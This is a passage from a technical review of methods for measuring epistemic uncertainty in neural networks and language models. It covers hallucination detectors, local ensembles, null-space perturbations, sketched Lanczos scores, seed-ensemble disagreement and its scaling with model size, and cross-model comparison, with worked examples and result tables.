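Another approach scores the answer as the model writes it. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two detectors from image classifiers by treating each possible next token as a class. Both detectors need the mean of the model's final activation vectors over its training data, which is impractical to compute for a web-sized corpus. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the mean from the model's output matrix, which has one row per token, and the constant biases that some models add to the tokens' scores.

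They assume that the mean lies near the point where the model favors no token over any other. The point where the scores vary least across the vocabulary is

z* = −(WᵀPW)⁺ WᵀP b

where P subtracts the average over the vocabulary and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for an ordinary inverse when none exists. Llama 3.2 has no biases, so b is zero and so is z*. This makes sense, because a vector of zeros gives every token the same score. But it also means that the estimate is zero for every model without biases, regardless of its training data.

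The first detector, NCI, then has a simple form. If w is the output row of the highest-scoring token and z is the current vector,

NCI(z) = ‖w‖ · cos(w, z − z*) = (w · z) / ‖z‖ when z* = 0

This is the top token's score divided by the length of the vector. The second detector, fDBD, measures how far the vector would have to move for another token to take first place, averaged over the alternatives. Both scores are averaged over all the tokens of an answer, and low values suggest an error. These are the AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones:

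| Model | Questions | Output perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Common sense (CSQA) | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Algebra (AQuA) | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.638 | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Common sense (CSQA) | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
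| Qwen2.5 7B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Algebra (AQuA) | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.771 |

Both detectors beat perplexity in every row, usually by a few points, and add almost no computing time. On the common-sense questions, Liu and colleagues also replaced the zero estimate with a mean computed from that benchmark's training questions, which lowered Llama's AUROC for NCI from 0.661 to 0.628. This doesn't show that zero is a good estimate of the mean over the pretraining data, because the mean over one benchmark may be far from it.

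The scores measure how strongly the model favors its top token, but a model can strongly favor a wrong token, as with Obama and Chicago. The scores also tend to be low when the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that several continuations are equally good. Liu and colleagues add that the scores' advantage over other methods can shrink on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions whose answers are often only a few tokens long. Questions about a name, such as when a strike began, usually have short answers too.

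## Small networks that fit the same data and disagree elsewhere

To check whether the training data determine a prediction, one can look for other models that fit the same data equally well and see whether they predict something else. This is more direct than checking for a familiar name or a small distance from a reference set, neither of which shows that the data determine the prediction.

A simple case is a linear model with two weights, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the training data are the point (1, 0) with target 1 and the point (2, 0) with target 2. Both points require w₁ = 1, but x₂ is 0 in both, so any value of w₂ fits perfectly. At the new point (1, 3), the model predicts 1 + 3w₂, which is 1 if w₂ is 0 and 16 if w₂ is 5.

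Whether the models that fit the data disagree at a point doesn't depend only on how far the point is from the data. At (10, 0), a long way from both training points, every model that fits predicts 10. At (1.5, 0.1), which is close to them, the prediction still depends a little on w₂. The models agree at (10, 0) because they are all assumed to be linear, and a model that allowed curves could predict anything there.

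### Twenty networks and a sine curve

Madras and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks of the same design, with two layers of three units each, on noisy points along the curve y = sin 4x. The points had x between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2, leaving a gap from 0 to 1. The team then compared the networks' predictions from x = −3 to x = 4.

The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends of the data. They agreed much more inside the gap, even though it contained no training points and the true curve climbs to a peak and drops below zero there. This is probably because such a small network has few smooth ways to join the two sides. If so, the agreement came from the networks' shared design, and someone who took it as proof of training support would have been wrong about the whole gap.

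### Measuring disagreement with one model

Training 20 copies of a large model is rarely practical. Madras and colleagues propose local ensembles, a method that estimates how much such copies would disagree from a single trained model. It measures how much a new prediction would move under small changes to the weights that leave the training loss almost unchanged.

The starting point is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors ξ_j are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue λ_j is the curvature of the loss along one of them. If training has reached a point θ* where the loss is level, a small change Δ in the weights gives

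L(θ* + Δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ · Σ λ_j · (ξ_j · Δ)²

Even a small change to the weights along a steep direction, where λ_j is large, makes the fit much worse, so the data constrain the weights there. The weights can change freely along flat directions, where λ_j is near zero. In *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) applied local ensembles to a network of about a thousand parameters that recognizes phases of quantum matter. They note that the vast majority of eigenvalues in trained networks are close to zero.

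The same change Δ moves the prediction at a new input x by about g(x) · Δ, where g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. Only the part of g(x) that lies along flat directions matters, because the data rule out the other changes. If the eigenvalues are sorted by size and the first m count as steep, the extrapolation score is the length of that part:

E_m(x) = √( Σ (ξ_j · g(x))² ), summed over the directions j > m

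Random shifts of the weights along the flat directions, with standard deviation σ in each, give the prediction at x a standard deviation of about σ · E_m(x).

In the linear example, the squared-error loss is 5(w₁ − 1)². Its curvature is 10 along w₁ and zero along w₂, so w₂ is the flat direction. The gradient of the prediction w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is simply the input itself:

| New point | Prediction | Gradient | Score |
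|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | (10, 0) | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.1) | 1.5 + 0.1w₂ | (1.5, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| (1, 3) | 1 + 3w₂ | (1, 3) | 3 |

A real network has too many flat directions to list. Madras and colleagues instead find the m steepest directions and remove the gradient's components along them. For (1, 3), the squared length of the gradient is 10 and the steep component contributes 1, which leaves 9, so the score is 3.

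An older method, the Laplace approximation, uses the same quantities but divides each squared term by its curvature. This gives 1/10 + 9/0 at (1, 3), which is infinite, as is the result at (1.5, 0.1), so the method can't rank the two points. Practical versions add a constant to every curvature to avoid dividing by zero.

### How well the score works

To test whether the score tracks real disagreement, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of four small datasets, changing only the random seed. For every test example, they averaged the score over the 20 networks and compared it with the spread of their predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and the age of abalone (a shellfish), and 0.50 for the progression of diabetes, where the data seem to be much noisier. An operator with one network couldn't average the score this way, and a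 single score is presumably less reliable.

On the sine curve, a single network's score separated points outside the training intervals from points inside them with an AUROC above 0.9, even with only the two steepest directions removed. But the score may still work poorly in the gap between the intervals. If the outside points were spread evenly, only a fifth of them fell in the gap, so a score that was perfect beyond the ends and no better than guessing in the gap would also reach 0.9.

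In another test, closer to the linear example, the researchers added to each dataset a feature that was always a fixed mixture of two existing features, so a network could use either the new feature or the old ones. At test time they sometimes replaced the new feature's value with one drawn independently, so each value still looked ordinary but the combination was new. The score detected these cases better than the distance to the nearest familiar example. The researchers did not compare it with Mahalanobis distance, which should also detect a broken linear relationship well, because the training data hardly vary in the direction that breaks it.

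The results were much less consistent on photographs of celebrities. In one task, the network had to identify men after training only on men with eyeglasses and women without them. It misclassified 3% of similar photographs but 98% of photographs of men without glasses and women with them, so it had evidently learned to detect glasses. One version of the score, based on the gradient of the loss, flagged the new combinations with an AUROC of 0.770, while the version based on the gradient of the prediction got 0.364. In another task, the network had to predict whether a face was labeled attractive, and that label always went with wearing a hat. There the prediction version did better, with 0.582 against 0.456 for the loss version, so an operator would not know in advance which version to use.

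The score did help choose new training data. The researchers started with 20 labeled images, then added ten more and retrained the network in each round. Picking the images with the highest scores reduced errors faster than picking at random, as one would expect if the score reflects missing knowledge.

### Perturbations that leave training predictions unchanged

A flat loss is an indirect sign that a change of weights is harmless. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, look instead for changes that keep the network's prediction on every training example the same. To a first approximation, these are the changes Δ for which g(x_i) · Δ = 0 for every output on every training example x_i. Together they form the null space, or kernel, of the matrix that stacks all the training gradients. The matrix is too large to handle at once, so the algorithm works through it in pieces:

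1. Split the training data into small batches, and let M_b be the matrix of gradients for batch b.
2. Draw a random change v for all the network's weights.
3. Remove the part of v that would alter the predictions on the first batch, by replacing v with v − M_bᵀ (M_b M_bᵀ)⁻¹ M_b v. Do the same for each of the other batches.
4. Repeat the whole cycle several times, because the correction for one batch can partly undo the correction for another.
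5. Add v to the trained weights, and record how much the prediction for the new input moves. The variance over many random draws is the uncertainty score.

In the linear example, suppose the random change is (0.4, 0.7). Step 3 removes the 0.4 and leaves (0, 0.7). The predictions at both training points stay the same, while the prediction at (1, 3) moves by 2.1.

The method guarantees zero variance on the training data, but only for a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights. It gives a positive variance to any new input whose gradients are not a combination of the training gradients. That includes new examples from the same source as the training data, so a detector still needs a variance threshold.

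In a toy regression, this method showed uncertainty in a gap between training points, but approximations that need less computation and ignore most connections between weights did not. This is encouraging after the sine-curve experiment, although the two experiments used different networks.

Miani and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 4 million parameters on celebrity photographs, leaving out three groups of faces. These are the AUROCs for detecting pictures of food and the missing groups:

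| Method | Food | Bald | Eyeglasses | Mustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest output of the classifier | 0.959 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Separately trained networks | 0.957 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Local ensembles | 0.951 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Fixed training predictions | 0.958 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Almost any method can tell food from faces. The new method helps with the missing groups, but its lead over local ensembles is small, and an AUROC of 0.66 for mustaches is still poor. On smaller classifiers, its gain over using the classifier's confidence ranged from large to none. It raised the AUROC on handwritten digits from 0.714 to 0.861 for a network trained on pictures of clothing, but the AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs stayed at 0.960 for a network trained on house numbers.

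The computation required rises steeply with the number of outputs, so a second version needs less by keeping only the loss on each training example fixed. This allows more changes, some of them harmful, and it lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 89.4% to 85.5%. The second version can handle an image transformer trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but it raised the AUROC on unfamiliar scenes only from 0.751 to 0.756.

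### A compressed version of the score

Local ensembles need a lot of memory. Madras and colleagues find the steep directions with the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian without storing the full Hessian. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors it produces less perpendicular, so the program has to store all of them to correct each new one. For k directions and p parameters, it stores k · p numbers.

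Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, reduce this with sketching, a random transformation that compresses a vector of p numbers to s numbers while roughly preserving lengths and angles. They compress each vector as soon as the algorithm produces it, make the compressed vectors perpendicular afterwards, and prove that reversing the usual order adds only a small error. They use the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, a close relative of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues.

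The method stores at most 4p + s(k + 1) numbers, where p is the number of parameters, k is the number of directions, and s is the length of each compressed vector. For a network with 200 million parameters, storing 100 directions would normally take 20 billion numbers. Compressing each vector to a million numbers reduces the total to at most about 0.9 billion.

The researchers then gave every method the same small budget, enough to store three copies of the network's parameters. The last row averages their results for eight classes of ImageNet pictures that they had left out of training:

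| Parameters | Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Local ensembles | Sketched score | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Digits | Clothing | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 40,000 | Clothing | Digits | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 200,000 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 4 million | Celebrity faces | Food | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 200 million | ImageNet | Missing classes | 0.58 | 0.62 | – |

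The sketched score beats ordinary local ensembles in most rows because it can remove more steep directions with the same memory. In the first row, both scores fail badly, ranking clothing as more familiar than digits, while separately trained networks do very well. On house numbers, however, the separately trained networks do worse than guessing, though only three of them fit within the budget. For the largest network, results for single classes ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes.

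### Obstacles in a language model

A 200-million-parameter image classifier is small next to a modern language model. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) notes that a model's full Hessian is far too large to store. Storing only the steep directions is also difficult. Madras and colleagues used 3,000 of them for a face classifier with 1.37 million parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, 3,000 directions would take up 42 terabytes at two bytes per number. Sketching could reduce this to somewhat more than 56 gigabytes, which is feasible.

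Computing time is harder to save. Each step of the Lanczos algorithm, like each cycle through the batches in the projection method, requires a pass over the training data. Developers often train a language model on most of its corpus only once, so a single cycle could take about as much computation as training another model from scratch. Using a sample of the corpus would take less, but the changes could then alter predictions on the rest. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out that the training data for current language models are usually unavailable, so outsiders often cannot use the full corpus.

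As an alternative, that paper skips the curvature and uses only the length of the gradient. This takes much less computation, but it mixes directions that the training data determine with directions they don't. In the linear example, the gradient has a length of 10 at (10, 0), where the prediction is certain, and only 3.2 at (1, 3), where the prediction could be anything. Such measures predicted correct answers better on some benchmarks than on others. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses another shortcut for models that control robots, changing selected weight matrices in a few random directions. The procedure doesn't keep the training predictions fixed, so the altered models may disagree simply because some have become worse.

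Researchers have computed rough curvature estimates for very large language models. *HessFormer* (2025) did so for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, but was limited to ten Lanczos steps because the vectors stopped being perpendicular after that. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026), also with ten steps, found extremely large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward in that direction, so the model is not at a minimum, although the simplest picture of local ensembles assumes it is. However, the training data are private, so the paper measured the loss on short Wikipedia passages, and a model need not be at a minimum on those even if it is at one on its training data.

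Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose m, the number of directions to treat as steep and remove. If m is too low, the score counts directions that the data determine, and if it is too high, the score misses some that the data leave undetermined. On the sine curve, removing ten directions worked best. On the celebrity photographs, removing more helped in two of the four tasks but not consistently in the others.

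A small change to the linear example shows why there may be no right answer. If we move the second training point from (2, 0) to (2, 0.1), w₂ must be 0 and the prediction at (1, 3) is 1. But if the second target were 2.1 instead of 2, w₂ would be 1 and the prediction would be 4. The curvature is about 0.004 in the flattest direction and 10 in the steepest, so the data determine the answer only if the targets have almost no noise.

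Text is noisy in the sense that many different words can follow the same passage. *Bayes without Underfitting* presents a method designed for data with little noise and leaves the noisy case unresolved. A language model also typically has far fewer parameters than training tokens, so there may be few changes to its parameters that leave every training prediction unchanged.

In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, changing an unused token's input row does not affect the training loss, but it can alter the model's response to any prompt containing that token. In principle, the score would therefore detect glitch tokens without a list of candidates. For an invented name made of familiar tokens, the relevant changes would be spread across weights that the model also uses for other text, and finding them would require the full calculation.

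Finally, a local method can't find solutions that are far from the trained one. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w²x₁ + wx₂, and the only training point is (1, 0) with target 1. Both w = 1 and w = −1 fit perfectly. The loss rises on both sides of each solution, so there is no flat direction and the extrapolation score is zero everywhere. But at (1, 3) the first solution predicts 4 and the second predicts −2. Madras and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their method can't fully replace an ensemble. Finding such solutions requires training several models separately, and models that share part of their training may end up too close together to reveal them.

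## Language models trained from different random seeds

A random seed sets a language model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Retraining a model with a different seed takes as much compute as the first run, so few groups have done it.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released one set of such runs in *PolyPythias*. They retrained five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, on the same data (the Pile), using nine new seeds for each model. Accuracy on standard tests hardly depended on the seed, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss had spiked during training.

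The individual answers depended much more on the seed. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds ended at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If models chose evenly among four options, chance agreement would be 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean agreement on 62.5% of the questions. Two runs can therefore get similar scores on a benchmark while giving different answers to many of its questions.

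Comparing the models' chosen answers is a crude measure, because a tiny change in two close probabilities can reverse the choice. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues (November 2026) instead compare the models' full probability distributions over the next token.

### Two measures of disagreement

Let q₁, …, q_S be the predictions of S models, the members of an ensemble, for the same next token. There are two common ways to pool them:

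arithmetic pool: q_A(y) = (1/S) · Σ q_s(y)

geometric pool: q_G(y) = (1/Z) · ( q₁(y) · … · q_S(y) )^(1/S)

Z is the sum of the geometric averages over all tokens, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms shows what the geometric pool does to the loss when the next token turns out to be y:

−log q_G(y) = (1/S) · Σ [ −log q_s(y) ] − ( −log Z )

The first term on the right is the members' average loss. The pool's loss is lower by −log Z, the geometric spread, whichever token comes next. The spread is zero if all members make the same prediction and positive otherwise, and we can compute it without knowing the correct token.

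The more common measure is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is the entropy of the arithmetic pool minus the members' average entropy:

BALD = H(q_A) − (1/S) · Σ H(q_s)

BALD is the mutual information between a randomly chosen ensemble member and a token drawn from that member's prediction. It measures how much the token reveals about which member was chosen.

Suppose two members assign probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) to two possible tokens. The geometric average for each token is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so Z = 0.6 and the spread is −log 0.6 = 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The arithmetic pool is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693, and each member has an entropy of 0.325, so BALD is 0.37.

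Now suppose that both members predict (0.5, 0.5). Spread and BALD are both zero, but the pooled prediction is the same (0.5, 0.5) as before. The pooled prediction alone therefore doesn't show whether the members are confident and contradict each other or agree that both outcomes are equally likely.

The disagreement measured in a small ensemble is lower than it would be in a large one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore multiply their measurements by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of models in the ensemble. This doubles the measurement for two models. The numbers in the example don't include this correction.

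### The error that all members share

A model's reducible loss is its loss L minus the irreducible loss E. Adding and subtracting the pool's loss splits the members' average reducible loss in two:

L_average − E = ( L_average − L_pool ) + ( L_pool − E )

The first part is the spread, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call visible because it shows up as disagreement among the members. The second part is the pool's own reducible loss, which they call invisible because comparing the members cannot detect an error that remains after pooling.

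With two tokens, we can calculate both parts for any true distribution. In the table, each prediction is the probability of the first token:

| Members' predictions | True probability | Reducible loss | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

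In the last row, both members are wrong in the same way, so they agree just as two perfect predictors do in the row above. BALD does not distinguish these cases either. People often treat the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, but in the last row that average is 0.69, while the true entropy is 0.33.

Members can share an error for several reasons. A small network may be unable to represent the right predictor, whatever its seed. The members may also lack the same data or share a weakness in their training procedure. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues emphasize limited capacity but acknowledge that their measurements include the other causes.

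### The models and the test texts

The study uses the Pythia runs and two other public series with several seeds per size. DataDecide has versions trained on the web collection C4 and on Dolma, and Delphi comes from Marin, an open research project. Alibaba has not released Qwen models with different seeds, so the researchers paired models of similar size from two generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which also differ in training data and procedure. The researchers also trained their own series of models, which have up to 170 million parameters and read text one byte at a time.

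The main test set was 96 English documents from the August 2026 crawl of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each contained a date between June and August. The aim was to find text the models were unlikely to have seen in training, though a new web page can quote old text.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested 32 passages from each of four specialized kinds of text: folk tunes in ABC notation, molecules written as SMILES strings, records of chess games, and mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean. Seed ensembles disagreed more on these than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times as much per byte.

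The researchers do not assume that the specialized texts lie outside the training data. The chess games date from 2013 and the tunes come from a database last updated in 2011, so both have been available for years. The spread also tends to be higher for tokens that are hard to predict, and a chess player usually has many reasonable moves. The result could therefore reflect sparse training data, difficult text, or both.

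### How disagreement changes with model size

In each series, the spread falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

spread ≈ c · N^(−γ)

The invisible part follows a similar law with a larger exponent:

| Models | Parameters | Exponent for the spread | Exponent for the invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide (C4) | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 |
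| DataDecide (Dolma) | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Qwen pairs | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Delphi | 0.4 billion to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Byte-level models | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 |

An exponent of 0.12 means that a model ten times as large has 24% less spread, and an exponent of 0.20 means 37% less. In the public series, the invisible part falls by between 42% and 53% for the same increase in size. The exact values depend on which model sizes the fit includes. Adding two smaller Pythia sizes lowers that series' exponent for the spread from 0.200 to 0.138.

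As models get larger, the error that disagreement misses shrinks faster than the error it reveals, so the revealed share grows. In Delphi, disagreement reveals 9% of the members' average reducible loss for the smallest models and 14% for the largest, which have about 22 times as many parameters. Across all the public seed ensembles, the share is between 5% and 15%.

In the byte-level models, the spread stayed nearly level with further training after about 25 bytes of training text per parameter. In the Qwen pairs, the spread dropped over roughly the first 16 tokens of context and then changed only slightly as prompts grew longer, even at 32,768 tokens.

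Pooling the members also improves predictions, which could help justify training the extra models. But on ordinary web text, most ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same budget. The ensembles did better on the specialized texts, where many beat the larger model.

### The unknown irreducible loss

Nobody knows how predictable web text is. We can measure the spread without knowing E, but not the invisible part or the visible share.

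Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate E by finding the level at which the models' loss curves would flatten out. Their best estimate for the 2026 text is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the loss that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model they tested, actually achieves on this text, since E can't be higher than that. The choice matters a great deal for the Delphi results:

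| Assumed irreducible loss | Visible share, smallest Delphi | Visible share, largest Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The last row assumes that a perfect model could predict every word on the web with certainty, which is absurd. The trend reverses in the public series only if E is below a threshold between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the series, which is well under the estimated range. The visible share therefore probably grows with size, but it may grow very slowly.

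Projections to larger models are much less certain. For Qwen-like pairs with a trillion parameters each, the estimated share ranges from 17% to 42%. Even this range depends on assuming that the visible and invisible parts each follow a power law. Assuming instead that the total reducible loss follows a power law fits the current data about equally well, but the projected share then eventually exceeds 100%, which is impossible.

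### Branching from a shared model

Training one model part of the way, copying it, and finishing the copies separately takes less compute than training each ensemble member from scratch. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their byte-level models, copying each model after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes of training text per parameter and continuing training to 200 bytes per parameter. The original and the copy trained on the same remaining text in different orders.

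If the models share the first b bytes per parameter out of a total of T, the fraction of the independent-seed spread that they lose is about

lost share ≈ 0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

The next table applies this formula and adds the computation that a pair of models saves:

| Training that the pair shares | Computation saved | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

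Branching halfway therefore saves a quarter of the training compute but loses nearly two thirds of the disagreement between models. Larger ensembles save more because all the copies share a single first stage. The last row is an extrapolation, since the latest branch the researchers tested came after 62.5% of training. The formula must also fail for models that share all of their training, because it predicts a loss of only 86% even though identical models cannot disagree at all.

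LoRA ensembles lose more of the spread between independently seeded models than ensembles that continue training all their weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each of several weight matrices. A LoRA ensemble uses several sets of these corrections to the same model. When the researchers trained pairs of LoRA ensemble members from the latest branching point, the pairs kept only 9% to 18% of the independent-seed spread, compared with 25% to 38% for pairs that continued training all their weights from that point. Larger corrections increased the spread in some models but not in others. The two kinds of pair also used different optimizer settings, so the small size of the corrections may not be the only cause of the difference.

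Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for fine-tuning in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They estimated the uncertainty of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from the curvature of the loss around its LoRA weights. The estimate stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used, though more data usually lowered it in their image classifiers. They suggest that pretraining on an enormous corpus had already determined most of the model's behavior. The branching results suggest that the method may also have been able to detect only the small part of the uncertainty that remains when everything but the LoRA weights is fixed.

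One way to restore the lost disagreement is to reward it during training. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this, the spread among the copies more than doubled, but the copies also became worse predictors, which canceled 93% to 106% of the gain from pooling. Most of the new disagreement came from new mistakes, so it revealed little about what the training data did not determine.

### What this means for methods that use one trained model

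Local ensembles vary a finished model's weights in directions that barely change the loss, so their members all share the same training run. If the branching results extend to local ensembles, these miss most of the disagreement between independent runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe this as a potential limitation of all methods that approximate uncertainty around a single solution, but they did not test those methods.

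The limitation may matter less for a detector than for an estimate of total uncertainty. A detector only needs to rank prompts correctly, so it would work just as well if a local method captured a fifth of the true disagreement on every prompt. It would fail if early training determines the model's answers to some prompts and late training determines its answers to others. The branching experiments measured average spread, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

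The same question applies to a method that trains small models to estimate a large one's uncertainty. In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trained six 3-billion-parameter models to imitate Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems. Their score is the disagreement among the small models plus the divergence of the small models' pooled prediction from the large model's. The estimate ranked tokens in nearly the same order as the intended target, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

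Park and colleagues created the target for the uncertainty estimate by adding random noise to the weights of a single 8-billion-parameter model, so even a perfect estimate would contain no information about what a separately trained Llama would predict. The score identified wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.784, about the same as a method that runs the large model several times. Small models without the special training reached 0.785, so the training improved the uncertainty estimate but did not make errors easier to find.

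The experiment also suggests that useful diversity comes from differences in training data. Small models that differed only in the noise added to their starting weights ended up almost identical, but training them on separate portions of the data made them disagree. The noise may have had so little effect because the small models all started from the same pretrained model.

### Whether large models average away their disagreement

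*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes that disagreement might shrink in larger models because of what happens when the members of an ensemble are themselves ensembles. This explanation is less reassuring than the possibility that larger models disagree less because they have learned more.

Suppose each of many models gives the first of two tokens a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Two individual models will often disagree, but two groups of 100 models will agree closely, because each group's average will typically be within about 0.04 of 0.5. Kirsch observed this effect with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. As the groups grew from one classifier to twelve, the disagreement between groups on pictures of house numbers fell sharply.

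The hypothesis is that a wide network does something similar internally, averaging many partial predictions before producing an output. In support of this, Kirsch split one wide network for handwritten digits into ten smaller ones by switching off different weights. These disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of full width. The experiment shows that a wide network can be divided this way, but not that averaging is why wide networks agree.

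The experiments used image classifiers and other small networks, so the evidence for language models is indirect. If the hypothesis holds for language models, a large model with no basis for choosing between two names might give each one 50%, and models trained from other seeds would all do the same. This uncertainty would be epistemic, but it would look the same as the uncertainty of a coin toss.

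### Average uncertainty and single prompts

A fall in average disagreement does not by itself make a detector worse, because AUROC depends on how disagreement ranks the inputs. When Kirsch trained wider networks on handwritten digits, the networks disagreed less on both digits and pictures of clothing, but the AUROC for telling the two apart rose slightly. In the experiment with groups of CIFAR-10 classifiers, the AUROC fell along with the disagreement.

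The scaling laws are statements about averages, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested how well the spread predicts a model's error at individual positions in a text. The true distribution of the next token is unknown, so they substituted the prediction of a larger model. They then measured R², the share of the variation in error that a score explains. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average error everywhere, and a negative value is worse than that. These are the results for the largest models in each series, from 1,280 positions in the 2026 text:

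| Models | Spread | One model's entropy | Probe on one model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide (C4) | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen pairs | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

This is the best evidence that comparing language models provides information that one model's probabilities lack. The result is modest, since the spread explains about a third of the variation or less in three of the four series. In the byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

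Using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth probably makes the spread look like a better measure than it is. The stand-in for the Qwen pairs was Qwen2.5-72B, which belongs to the same series as half of the models under test. The test counts any mistakes it shares with them as correct predictions. The researchers also did not test whether a threshold on the spread would separate one kind of prompt from another. The average spread for chess or Lean could be several times higher than for web text even if many individual positions overlapped.

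### Comparing models from different companies

Five companies have already paid to train five different models, and anyone can compare their answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The method needs only the text of the answers:

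1. Sample several answers to the same question from each model.
2. Measure how similar the answers of the model under test are to each other. One minus this average is the aleatoric score.
3. Measure how similar they are to the other models' answers. One minus this average is the total score.
4. Subtract the aleatoric score from the total score to get the epistemic score.

For example, suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to the other models' answers. The aleatoric score is 0.05, which looks very safe, but the total score is 0.60 and the epistemic score is 0.55.

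The epistemic score helps most with confident mistakes. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones. With the same number of sampled answers, using the total score instead of the aleatoric score raised the AUROC for finding wrong answers by 0.15 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing.

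The method works poorly when a question has many good answers. Two models can write equally accurate summaries of the same article that have little in common, and the score then treats the difference as uncertainty. (Spread avoids this problem because it compares probabilities for the same next token.)

Disagreement between different companies' models is also weaker evidence about any one training corpus than disagreement between seeds. The seed experiments hold the data fixed, so their models can't disagree because of differences in training data. If Google's model and IBM's give different dates for a battle, perhaps only one of the two corpora contained the date. This may not matter to an operator who wants to catch wrong answers, but the disagreement doesn't show that Google's corpus left its model's answer undetermined.

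### Agreement where there is no evidence

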